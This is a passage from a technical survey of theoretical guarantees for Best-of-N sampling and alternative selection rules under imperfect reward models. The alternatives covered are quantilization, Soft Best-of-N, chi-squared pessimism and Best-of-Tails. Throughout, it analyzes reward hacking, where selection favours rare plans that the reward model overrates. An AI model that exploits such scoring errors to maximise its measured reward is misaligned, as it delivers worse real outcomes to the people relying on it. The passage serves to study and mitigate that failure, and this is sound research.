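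The bounds again depend on the reward model's average squared error $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$ and on $C$, the coverage coefficient of a comparison policy $\pi^*$. A higher $C$ means the base distribution covers $\pi^*$ less well. $C$ is 1 if $\pi^*$ is the base distribution itself. It is 10 if one base draw in ten is correct and $\pi^*$ returns only correct answers, in proportion to their base probabilities. In that case, $C$ is also the average number of draws needed to find a correct answer.

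No selection rule can guarantee a regret below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}$, the limit from the previous section. The proof gives every plan the same score, so the scores contain no information. Let $\hat\pi$ be the planner's resulting distribution over plans. The proof then raises the true reward of plans that $\pi^*$ chooses more often than $\hat\pi$ does, and lowers it for the others, by as much as the average squared error allows. The planner's regret is then

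$$\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{\sum_y\frac{(\pi^*(y)-\hat\pi(y))^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}}.$$

The proof uses the base distribution as the comparison policy if the planner strays far from it, and a distant policy if the planner stays close. The sum is at least $C/16$ in both cases.

### The upper bound

Let $R_{\max}$ be the range of the rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that once N exceeds a constant times $C\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2)$, the regret of Best-of-N is at most a constant times

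$$\underbrace{R_{\max}\,\frac{C\,\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2)}{N}}_{\text{search term}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sqrt{N\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}}_{\text{error term}}.$$

The search term covers the risk that the sample contains no plan as good as one drawn from $\pi^*$. The proof compares Best-of-N with a hypothetical sampler that uses $\pi^*$ to select from the same N draws. This sampler checks the draws in order, accepts plan $y$ with probability $\pi^*(y)/(M\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, capped at 1, and returns the first plan it accepts. A larger $M$ brings the sampler closer to $\pi^*$ but makes it accept fewer plans. Its output differs from a draw from $\pi^*$ with probability of order $C/M+e^{-N/M}$, and setting $M$ to N divided by the logarithm gives the search term. Best-of-N always returns a plan that scores at least as high as the sampler's, because it takes the highest-scored plan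 in the same sample.

The error term covers the difference between that high score and the true reward. A plan can be returned only if it appears among the N draws, so Best-of-N multiplies its base probability by at most N. It therefore multiplies the average squared error by at most N, and taking the square root gives the error term.

Other measures of how far Best-of-N moves from the base distribution grow much more slowly. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites an upper bound of $\ln N-1+1/N$ on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, which is 1.4 for ten draws and 5.9 for 1,000. A small divergence doesn't rule out reward hacking, because the probability of one rare, overrated plan can still increase several hundredfold.

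For a reward range of 1, a coverage coefficient of 10 and a root-mean-square error $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ of 0.01, the bound without its unknown constants is $92.1/N+0.01\sqrt N$.

| N | Search term | Error term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| 300 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 700 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The sum is smallest near N = 700, at about 0.4. The general limit, also without its constant, is $\sqrt{10\times0.0001}$, or about 0.03. Huang and colleagues prove that limit only for coverage coefficients of 16 or more, so the comparison is illustrative. With a reward model that is off by only 0.01 on typical plans, the Best-of-N guarantee therefore allows a loss of about 40% of the reward range.

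The bound describes the worst case and can be far above the actual loss. In the opening example, the average squared error is about 0.001, so the bound at N = 100 is about 1, but Best-of-N loses 0.10. The theorem is more useful for showing how the best N depends on the errors and the coverage than for predicting a planner's performance.

### Matching lower bounds

A sharper analysis could not remove the growth with N. Huang and colleagues prove that for every N above a constant there is a problem with a small coverage coefficient on which Best-of-N loses at least order $\sqrt{N\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also give a simpler construction with only three plans. For N = 700 and the values above, it looks like this:

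| Plan | Base probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.93% | 0 | 0 |
| Best | 10% | 1 | 0.978 |
| Overrated | 0.07% (1 in 1,400) | 0.735 | 1 |

The average squared error is 0.0001, as required. A sample of 700 draws contains the overrated plan 39% of the time. Best-of-N has a regret of 0.265 in those cases, so its expected regret is about 0.10.

This construction sets how rare the overrated plan is according to N. With only 100 draws, the planner's loss on the same problem would be about 0.02, because the overrated plan would appear in 7% of samples. The theorem therefore means that a small average error is compatible with a large loss for any large N, not that every planner gets worse as N grows.

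On a fixed problem, the loss also stops growing at some point, because the average error of the returned plan cannot exceed the largest error on any plan. Aminian and colleagues use a measure of this kind to analyze Soft Best-of-N, which applies the Boltzmann rule to the N scores and becomes Best-of-N as the temperature approaches zero. Their measure gives large errors more weight as the temperature falls, and in the limit it equals the square of the largest error. A bound based on the largest error is useful only if the model has no large errors, even on plans that the base distribution almost never produces.

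Choosing the best N does not close the gap to the general limit either. Huang and colleagues show this with an infinite list of plans, where plan $i$ has base probability $3/4^i$. The comparison policy chooses plan $i$ with probability $1/2^i$ up to a cut-off, and chooses later plans in proportion to their base probabilities. With the cut-off at plan 20, the coverage coefficient is only 7.7, although the comparison policy chooses every later plan about a million times as often as the base distribution does.

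Suppose the plans from the tenth onwards are each worth 1 and all others are worth 0. The comparison policy picks a plan worth 1 with probability 1/512, but a single draw from the base distribution produces one with probability only 1/262,144. A sample of 256 draws therefore contains one with probability at most 1/1,024. Even with perfect scores, every selection rule has an expected value at least 1/1,024 below the comparison policy's. For larger samples, a similar example that starts from a later plan gives a loss of order $1/N$.

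Best-of-N can therefore incur a loss of order $1/N$ on some problems and of order $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ on others. The two are equal at $N=\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{-2/3}$, where both are $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$, and any other N makes one of them larger. For an error of 0.01, this loss is 0.046, compared with 0.01 for the general limit, ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage in both. Halving the general limit requires halving the reward model's error, while halving the guarantee of a well-tuned Best-of-N requires cutting the error to about a third.

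### Uniform coverage

Best-of-N has a better guarantee if the comparison policy chooses no plan much more often than the base distribution does. Let $C_\infty$ be the largest value of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over all plans. Huang and colleagues prove that for $N\ge C_\infty$, the regret is at most a constant times

$$R_{\max}\,e^{-N/C_\infty}+\sqrt{N\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}.$$

The search term now falls exponentially in N. With $M=C_\infty$, the plans that the imaginary sampler accepts are distributed exactly according to $\pi^*$. It accepts each draw with probability $1/C_\infty$, so the chance that it rejects all N is at most $e^{-N/C_\infty}$. Best-of-N can therefore use a much smaller N, which keeps the error term small. With $C_\infty=10$ and an error of 0.01, the sum of the search and error terms is smallest near N = 50, at about 0.08, compared with 0.4 near N = 700 under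 the weaker condition. The best guarantee matches the general limit up to a logarithmic factor, with $C_\infty$ in place of $C$.

The two coverage measures are equal when every answer is either right or wrong and the comparison policy picks among the right ones in proportion to their base probabilities. If one draw in ten is correct, both are 10. Huang and colleagues therefore expect a well-tuned Best-of-N to do nearly as well as any other rule on such tasks. They expect a larger gap when answers differ in quality by degrees, for example when graders assess a whole proof instead of only its final answer.

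### Win rate instead of expected reward

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, by Sriraman and Block, questions whether expected reward is the right measure. Developers often rely on comparisons between responses both to train reward models and to evaluate language models, so they may never observe numerical true rewards. Best-of-N also uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves its choices unchanged but can greatly increase the reward model's squared error.

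Sriraman and Block therefore measure a policy by its win rate, the probability that its plan has a higher true reward than a plan drawn from the base distribution, with ties counting as half a win. They measure the reward model by its pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the probability that the model and the true reward disagree about which of two base draws is better. If only one of them rates the two draws equally, that counts as half a disagreement.

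In place of the coverage coefficient, they use the part of the comparison policy that exceeds $M$ times the base distribution:

$$\mathcal E_M=\sum_y\max\{\pi^*(y)-M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),\,0\}.$$

This is the share of $\pi^*$ that the imaginary sampler cannot imitate at a given $M$. For any $M$, the win rate of Best-of-N falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

$$(M+N)\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\mathcal E_M+e^{-N/M}.$$

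The proof has the same structure as Huang and colleagues' proof, but pairwise error averages disagreements instead of squared errors, so the N-fold increase in a plan's probability multiplies it directly, without a square root. This gives a tighter bound for small N when errors are rare but large. In the opening example, the pairwise error is about 0.0011 and the average squared error is about 0.001. With ten draws, $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is 0.011, close to the actual 1% chance of choosing the overrated plan, while $\sqrt{N\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}$ is 0.10.

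Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound for every selection rule in the framework. When the base distribution spreads its probability over a continuum of plans, some problem with pairwise error at most $\varepsilon$ makes the rule fall short by at least a constant times

$$\inf_M\{M\varepsilon+\mathcal E_M\}.$$

Best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit if N is about $M\ln(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$ for the best $M$. For example, suppose the comparison policy chooses only correct answers, one draw in ten is correct, and the pairwise error is 0.001. The best $M$ is then 10, so the lower bound is 0.01. Best-of-N with 69 draws has an upper bound of 0.08, again without constants. This number of draws is also close to the minimum, because some problems provably require about $M$ draws, ignoring logarithms, even with perfect scores.

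Drawing too many plans is still harmful under this measure. The worthless plan in the opening example never beats another plan, yet Best-of-N returns it 63% of the time at N = 1,000. A good result on a reward-model test also doesn't guarantee that a large N is safe. The best reward model in HelpSteer2-Preference misordered about 6% of the pairs on RewardBench. If the pairwise error on base draws were as high, the error part of the bound would reach 1 at about 17 draws, and the bound would guarantee nothing beyond that. But RewardBench pairs are not random base draws, so the actual pairwise error could be higher or lower.

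Many evaluations compare a model with a stronger one instead of with its own base distribution. Sriraman and Block extend the upper bound to that case by multiplying the error part by $L$, the largest ratio of the stronger model's probability of a response to the base distribution's. This ratio could be very large for long texts because small differences in each word's probability multiply.

### Why the results do not conflict

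A planner can lose a lot of reward while its win rate hardly changes. Suppose one plan beats 99% of base draws and has a reward of 0.5, while another beats 99.9% and has a reward of 1. A planner that returns the first plan loses half the possible reward but less than one percentage point of win rate. The lower bounds of Huang and colleagues rely on rare plans like these, which, as Sriraman and Block point out, have little effect on the win rate.

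Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of expected reward. Suppose the model gives the same top score to 1% of base draws, and that a tenth of these plans are worthless while the rest are equally valuable. The pairwise error is just under 0.1%. Because the top plans are tied, the worthless ones could be those that a selection rule picks most often, whatever the rule. The rule would then earn at least 10% less than a policy that chooses only the valuable plans. Sriraman and Block allow rewards of any size, so this loss can be arbitrarily large. With rewards between 0 and 1, it would be at least 0.1 if the valuable plans are worth 1.

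A low pairwise error also does not imply a low squared error, or vice versa. A model whose scores are all twice the true reward has a pairwise error of zero but a large squared error. Suppose instead that one draw in ten is an excellent plan and the others differ in value by at most 0.005. If each score is too high or too low by 0.01 at random, the root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but the model misorders at least 20% of pairs. Most of these mistakes barely reduce the expected reward, because the plans are nearly equal.

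The two papers agree when answers are either right or wrong. A policy's advantage in win rate is then exactly half its advantage in the probability of being right, and both papers find that a well-tuned Best-of-N is close to optimal. For other plans, the better measure depends on what the plan is for. A courier company wants to save minutes on the road, so the size of the difference between routes matters, and the warning from Huang and colleagues applies. For chat replies that people only compare with each other, win rate is at least as natural a measure.

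### Choosing N

The formulas for the best N depend on quantities that a planner in fixed-model search cannot observe. For expected reward, the best N is of order $\big(R_{\max}\,C\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\big)^{2/3}$, so the planner needs both the reward model's error and the coverage coefficient. For win rate, it needs the pairwise error and $\mathcal E_M$. All of these can vary between prompts. The planner cannot compute either error measure from the scores alone, because both depend on true rewards.

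Checking some plans by hand can miss an overrated one. If a developer labels 500 base draws with their true rewards, the overrated plan from the opening example is absent 61% of the time, and the reward model then looks almost perfect. To have a 95% chance of drawing a plan of base probability $1/N$, the developer needs about $3N$ labelled draws, or 2,100 for N = 700. With that many labels for a single prompt, the developer could just use the best labelled plan. Choosing one N by testing on many prompts is more practical, but it does not protect the prompts for which that N is too large.

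In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) try to estimate a limit on N from the scores alone. They consider tasks with right and wrong answers, where Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Drawing two answers instead of one helps if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With many draws, only the upper tails of the score distributions for right and wrong answers matter.

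Suppose both distributions are normal, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong answers. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy first rises with N and eventually falls to zero. The highest scores of the two groups draw level at roughly

$$N^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

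If correct answers have the larger spread, accuracy approaches 1 as N grows, but the failure rate falls only as a power of N. With a perfect checker, it would fall exponentially.

The turning point $N^\star$ is very sensitive to the spreads. When the means differ by 2 and $\sigma_c$ is 1, raising $\sigma_w$ from 1.5 to 1.6 lowers $N^\star$ from about 2,980 to about 260. Yano and colleagues also note that $N^\star$ is where the two highest scores meet, not where accuracy is greatest.

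Their stopping rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores, treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops sampling early if the estimates predict reward hacking. The rule needs no labels, but it assumes that the reward model scores correct answers higher on average. If the model systematically scores wrong answers higher, the rule mislabels the groups. It also extrapolates the tails from mostly typical scores, so it could easily miss an overrated plan that appears once in 1,000 draws. An alternative is to change the selection rule so that its preference for rare plans no longer grows with N. N then doesn't need to be precise, but the planner has to decide how cautious to be.

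## Bounds for randomised and pessimistic selection

With Best-of-N, drawing more plans moves selection further from the base distribution, because the probability of selecting a rare plan can rise up to N-fold. Other selection rules control this shift with a separate parameter, so the planner can draw any number of plans without giving rare errors more weight.

### Quantilization

Quantilization samples plans from the top-scoring fraction $1/M$ of the base distribution, in proportion to their base probabilities. With $M=100$, the planner samples from the top 1%. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule for cases in which the score leaves out something that matters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

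Let $c(y)\ge0$ be any cost that the score ignores. Quantilization gives each plan in the top fraction $M$ times its base probability and every other plan none, so

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_M}[c]=\sum_y\pi_M(y)\,c(y)\;\le\;\sum_y M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,c(y)=M\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c].$$

The expected cost is at most $M$ times the base average, however wrong the reward model is. The proof fails if costs can be negative. If half of all plans cost $1$ and the other half cost $-1$, the base average is zero, but the plans in the top-scoring half could all cost $1$. The bound is also of little use when the base average is high. If one draw in a million causes damage of a million, the base average is $1$, and $M=100$ allows an expected damage of $100$.

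In the earlier Best-of-N example, one draw in 1,000 is a worthless plan with the highest score, and one in ten is a good plan that scores just below it. With $M=100$, the overrated plan makes up a tenth of the top 1%, so quantilization chooses it 10% of the time and a good plan 90%. With $M=10$, the figures are 1% and 99%, which is better than Best-of-N achieves at any sample size. With $M=1{,}000$, quantilization always chooses the overrated plan.

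Quantilization gives little protection when many base draws share the same error. If 5% of them exploit one flaw in the reward model and outscore all others, a quantilizer with $M=20$ samples only from those draws. Everitt and colleagues describe this problem for an agent that samples among high-reward policies. If there are many ways to reach one corrupt state with a high observed reward, the top policies may differ only in their route to it. They therefore require that the policies in the pool get their reward from different states. They also point out that if a policy has many sources of reward, it is very unlikely that all of them are corrupt.

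Among policies that raise no plan's probability more than $M$-fold, quantilization has the highest expected score, because it gives the top-scoring plans as much probability as the limit allows. A comparison policy within the same limit can therefore earn more true reward only if the scores contain errors. These errors average at most $\sqrt M\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ for any such policy, so the regret is at most $2\sqrt M\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. For $M=10$ and a root-mean-square error $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ of 0.01, the bound is 0.063.

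### The same rule from a penalty

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* derives quantilization in a different way. Sriraman and Block look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r(y)]-R_{\max}\,\mathcal E_M(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal E_M(\pi)$ is the amount of probability that $\pi$ places above $M$ times the base distribution. Moving probability above that limit costs $R_{\max}$ per unit and raises the expected score by at most $R_{\max}$ per unit, so it never pays. The best policy therefore fills the limit for the highest-scoring plans, as quantilization does. A penalty smaller than $R_{\max}$ can lead to a more complicated rule.

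To apply the rule, the planner draws $N$ plans, keeps the $\lceil N/M\rceil$ with the highest scores and returns one of them at random. For $N$ up to $M$, this is Best-of-N. For larger $N$, no plan's probability rises more than $M$-fold. With $M=100$, the chance of returning the overrated plan in the example is therefore at most 10%.

Sriraman and Block prove that the win rate falls short of the comparison policy's by at most a constant times

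$$\mathcal E_M(\pi^*)+M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\frac1N.$$

The pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is now multiplied by $M$ instead of $N$, so the bound improves as $N$ grows. The last term comes from estimating the top fraction from a finite sample and is usually tiny. If the scores were right, sampling from the exact top 1% would win 99.5% of comparisons with base draws, and sampling from the top 1% of 1,000 draws would win 99.45%.

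When the opponent is a stronger language model, the last term grows to $\sqrt{M/N}$, because the opponent's responses may cluster around the cut-off score, where a small sampling error changes the outcome of many comparisons. With $M=100$, reducing this term to 0.1 takes 10,000 draws. Sriraman and Block expect Best-of-N to remain the dominant method where a decline at large N is not a concern, because $M$ needs tuning just as N does.

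### Soft Best-of-N

Soft Best-of-N replaces the sharp cut-off with the Boltzmann rule. It draws N plans and returns plan $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\eta\hat r(y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^N e^{\eta\hat r(y_j)}},$$

where $\eta$ is the inverse temperature. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no plan in the sample has more than $e^\eta$ times the weight of another. A plan's probability can therefore rise by at most the factor

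$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-\eta}},$$

which stays below $e^\eta$ however many plans the planner draws. Aminian and colleagues prove that the logarithm of this factor bounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base distribution. For 1,000 draws, the bound is 2.0 at $\eta=2$, 4.9 at $\eta=5$ and 6.9 for the maximum.

Aminian and colleagues first convert each score into its percentile among base draws, so only the order of the scores matters. In the example, Soft Best-of-N with percentile scores, many draws and $\eta=46$ gives almost the same result as Best-of-46. It returns the overrated plan about 4% of the time and a good plan about 95% of the time, and drawing more plans does not change these rates.

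Their regret bound uses the square root of the error measure from the previous section, which they call the tilted error:

$$\delta_\eta=\sqrt{\frac1\eta\ln\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\eta(r^*(y)-\hat r(y))^2}\Big]}.$$

Let $C_{\text{true}}$ be 1 divided by the base probability of the truly best plans, and $C_{\text{score}}$ the same for the highest-scoring plans. Compared with always choosing a truly best plan, the regret of Soft Best-of-N is at most

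$$\delta_\eta\big(\sqrt{C_{\text{score}}}+\sqrt{C_{\text{true}}}\big)+2\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac{C_{\text{score}}-1}{N}\Big)}+\frac{\ln C_{\text{true}}}{\eta}.$$

The first term comes from the reward model's errors, the second from the limited number of draws, and the third from sometimes choosing lower-scoring plans. For Best-of-N, the third term disappears, but $\delta_\eta$ becomes the largest error on any plan, $\delta_\infty$. With unlimited draws, a positive temperature therefore has the smaller bound when

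$$\frac{\ln C_{\text{true}}}{\eta}<(\delta_\infty-\delta_\eta)\big(\sqrt{C_{\text{score}}}+\sqrt{C_{\text{true}}}\big).$$

Suppose both coverage numbers are 10, and the percentile scores are off by 0.3 on one draw in 1,000 and by 0.01 on all others. At $\eta=25$, the bound is about 0.22 for Soft Best-of-N and 1.9 for Best-of-N. If all scores were exact, the Best-of-N bound would be zero, but smoothing would still add 0.09 to the Soft Best-of-N bound.

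A smaller upper bound does not prove that smoothing helps. In this example, the highest-scoring plans make up a tenth of the base distribution, so at most 1% of those plans can have the large error. If Best-of-N breaks ties at random, it loses less than 0.02, even though its bound is larger than the reward range.

Aminian and colleagues also compared the two rules on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. A small language model, OLMo 2 1B, wrote up to 256 replies per prompt, and harmlessness scores from another language model stood in for the true reward. With a weak reward model, Best-of-N's scores declined at large N, and smoothing reduced the decline. The differences were small, with all scores between about 0.48 and 0.52. With a strong reward model, scores reached about 0.85.

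### InferenceTimePessimism

Quantilization with $M=10$ cannot fully imitate a policy that chooses some plans 50 times as often as the base distribution does, even if that policy rarely chooses them. The resulting shortfall in reward is at most $R_{\max}C/M$, where $C$ is the policy's coverage coefficient. Choosing $M$ to balance this shortfall against the error term $2\sqrt M\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ gives a regret bound of order $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$, the same rate as for a well-tuned Best-of-N.

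Huang and colleagues reach the better rate of order $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. Instead of limiting the increase for each plan separately, it penalises the average increase. The policy it aims for maximises

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r(y)]-\beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi),\qquad D_{\chi^2}(\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\Big)^2\right]=\tfrac12(C_\pi-1).$$

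Here $C_\pi$ is the coverage coefficient of the planner's own policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The chi-squared divergence $D_{\chi^2}$ suits the problem because the average error of the scores under $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C_\pi}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, so the penalty rises with the possible error. Always choosing a plan with base probability $p$ incurs a penalty of $\tfrac\beta2(1/p-1)$, so a rare plan needs a much higher score to justify always choosing it.

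At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one chosen plan to another must bring no gain. This makes each plan's increase a linear function of its score, down to a cut-off $\lambda$:

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\Big\{\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\Big\}.$$

The cut-off is also the normalising constant, because the probabilities add up to 1 for only one value of $\lambda$. The algorithm approximates this policy in four steps:

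1. It draws N plans from the base distribution and scores them.
2. It sorts the scores and finds the $\hat\lambda$ for which the average of $\max\{(\hat r(y_i)-\hat\lambda)/\beta,0\}$ over the sample is 1.
3. It draws N new plans and goes through them in order, accepting plan $y$ with probability $\max\{\hat r(y)-\hat\lambda,0\}/(R_{\max}-\hat\lambda)$.
4. It returns the first plan it accepts, or one further base draw if it accepts none.

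In the running example, let the overrated plan score 1, the good plans 0.99 and all others 0. With $\beta=0.05$, the cut-off is about 0.495. The overrated plan becomes 10.1 times as likely as under the base distribution, and the good plans become 9.9 times as likely. The algorithm accepts about one draw in ten, so 100 draws are almost always enough for the third step.

| Rule | Chance of returning the overrated plan | Chance of returning a good plan |
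|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, N = 5,000 | 99% | 0.7% |
| Quantilization, $M=100$ | 10% | 90% |
| Quantilization, $M=10$ | 1% | 99% |
| Soft Best-of-N with percentile scores, $\eta=46$ | 4% | 95% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, $\beta=0.05$ | 1% | 99% |

(The last four rows are for large samples.)

The regret bound for the exact policy has a short proof. Since $\pi$ maximises the penalised score, the comparison policy's expected score is higher by at most $\tfrac\beta2(C-C_\pi)$. Errors in the scores can add at most $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt C$ for the comparison policy and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C_\pi}$ for $\pi$. The latter is at most $\tfrac\beta2C_\pi+\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2/(2\beta)$, so $C_\pi$ cancels and the total is

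$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt C+\frac{\beta C}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{2\beta}.$$

Raising $\beta$ reduces the planner's exposure to reward-model errors but can keep it too close to the base distribution. The best value, $\beta=\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}/\sqrt C$, gives a bound of $2\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt C$, which matches the limit for all selection rules up to a constant factor. For a coverage coefficient of $C=10$ and an error of $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}=0.01$, the bound is 0.063. This is the same as for quantilization with $M=10$, but the comparison policy may now choose some plans far more than ten times as often as the base distribution does.

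Huang and colleagues prove that the sampled version has the same bound, up to constants, once N exceeds a constant times

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\ln\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}.$$

In this example, that is about 4,700 draws, ignoring the unknown constant, compared with 700 for the best Best-of-N bound. Any rule that reaches the limit needs at least order $1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ draws on some problems, so much of this computation is unavoidable. For a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee holds at every larger N. Performance that starts above the guaranteed level can still decline, but it cannot fall below that level.

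### Why a Kullback-Leibler penalty can fail

Training methods for language models usually penalise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead. The best policy under that penalty gives each plan a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$. Soft Best-of-N with unconverted scores approximates this policy. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the policy can fail to achieve the guarantee of the chi-squared rule for every choice of $\beta$.

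The KL penalty rises too slowly as plans become rarer. Always choosing a plan that the base distribution produces once in a million draws incurs a penalty of $13.8\beta$ under KL and about $500{,}000\beta$ under chi-squared. A larger $\beta$ makes the KL penalty stricter, but it also makes the planner less likely to choose good plans that are only moderately rare.

Suppose one sampled plan in ten has a true value of 1/3 and is scored correctly, one in 1,000 is worthless but scores 1, and the rest are worthless and score 0. At the best possible $\beta$, about 0.16, the KL rule returns a good plan only 36% of the time, an overrated plan 21% of the time, and a plan that scores 0 the other 43%. The chi-squared rule with $\beta=0.034$ returns a good plan 97% of the time.

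Sampling exactly from the KL rule can also take a great deal of computation. Its weights can differ by a factor of $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, and rejection sampling needs about that many draws, or 485 million for a reward range of 1 and $\beta=0.05$. The chi-squared rule needs on the order of $R_{\max}/\beta$ draws, which is 20 here.

### Where the chi-squared rule loses

The chi-squared rule depends on the size of the differences between scores, which may mean little if the reward model learned from comparisons. Sriraman and Block construct a problem with three kinds of plan to show the consequences for win rate. One version of it looks like this:

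| Plan | Base probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Good | 9.9% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Overrated | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model orders 99.8% of pairs correctly. Quantilization with $M=10$ does not depend on the size of the gap between 0.1 and 1, and returns the overrated plan 1% of the time. The chi-squared rule returns it at least 9% of the time at any setting that excludes ordinary plans. Compared with always choosing a good plan, the chi-squared rule loses at least 0.087 in win rate, while quantilization loses 0.0095. Sriraman and Block prove that the ratio of these losses can be arbitrarily large.

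This does not contradict the regret theorem, because the scores in the table have a large squared error. Converting them to percentiles would also solve the problem here. The good plan would then score 0.999 and the ordinary one 0.9, and the chi-squared rule could also reduce the chance of returning the overrated plan to 1%. But percentiles discard the size of the differences, which is useful when the reward model has learned it correctly.

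### Good plans that are rare

Rules that penalise rare plans also penalise those whose high scores are accurate. Suppose one draw in 10,000 is correct and scores 1, and all others are wrong and score 0. With $\beta=0.05$, the chi-squared rule returns the correct plan only 0.2% of the time, however many plans it draws. Best-of-N returns it 63% of the time with 10,000 draws and 99% with 50,000.

*Best-of-Tails* adapts the amount of pessimism to the scores for each prompt. It describes the top of the score distribution by an index $\kappa$, where the probability that a score is within $u$ of the maximum of 1 is roughly $u^{1/\kappa}$. About 32% of draws score above 0.9 when $\kappa=2$, but only one in 100,000 does when $\kappa=0.2$. The paper calls the first kind of distribution heavy-tailed and the second light-tailed, although "heavy tail" usually means that extreme values are possible but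 rare.

The paper compares Boltzmann weights with weights that rise linearly with the score. Its approximate regret formula adds a penalty for moving away from the base distribution and subtracts the gain in expected score. When many plans score near the maximum, the penalty dominates and linear weights do better. When high scores are rare, Boltzmann weights do better because they separate the few top plans more strongly from the rest.

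*Best-of-Tails* moves between these two cases with a penalty called the Tsallis divergence, whose order $\alpha$ runs from 1 (the KL penalty) to 2 (the chi-squared penalty). At a temperature $\tau$, a plan in the sample gets the weight

$$\Big[1+(\alpha-1)\frac{\hat r(y)}{\tau}\Big]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

With $\tau=0.1$, a plan that scores 1 has 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 as $\alpha$ approaches 1, 2.9 times at $\alpha=1.5$ and 1.8 times at $\alpha=2$. To choose $\alpha$, the planner estimates $\kappa$ from the top $K$ scores with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values:

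$$\hat\kappa=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\ln\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}},\qquad \alpha=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0},$$

where $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score and $\kappa_0$ sets the midpoint. If the three highest scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and $K=2$, the estimate is 1.04, close to the value of 1 for evenly spread scores.

In a test on AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, the true reward of Best-of-N and Soft Best-of-N eventually fell as N grew, and InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. *Best-of-Tails* kept a high reward at large N. The test used a second reward model in place of the true reward, so it would not reveal errors that both models share. According to the paper, the Hill estimator can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and scores with several separate peaks can make it inaccurate.

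The pessimistic end of this family is weaker than the algorithm of Huang and colleagues because its weights have no cut-off. Suppose the ordinary plans in the running example score 0.5 instead of 0. With the *Best-of-Tails* weights at $\alpha=2$, the chance of returning a good plan is then at most 18% at any temperature. With the cut-off and $\beta=0.05$, it is 98%. The theoretical comparison in *Best-of-Tails* is therefore too unfavourable to pessimism.

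It is also impossible to tell from the score distribution whether a rare high score is right. If a plan with a score of 1 appears once in 10,000 draws, the distribution, and therefore $\alpha$, is the same whether the plan is correct or overrated. Becoming more optimistic when high scores are rare helps if the plan is correct but does harm if it is overrated.

### Filtering by frequency

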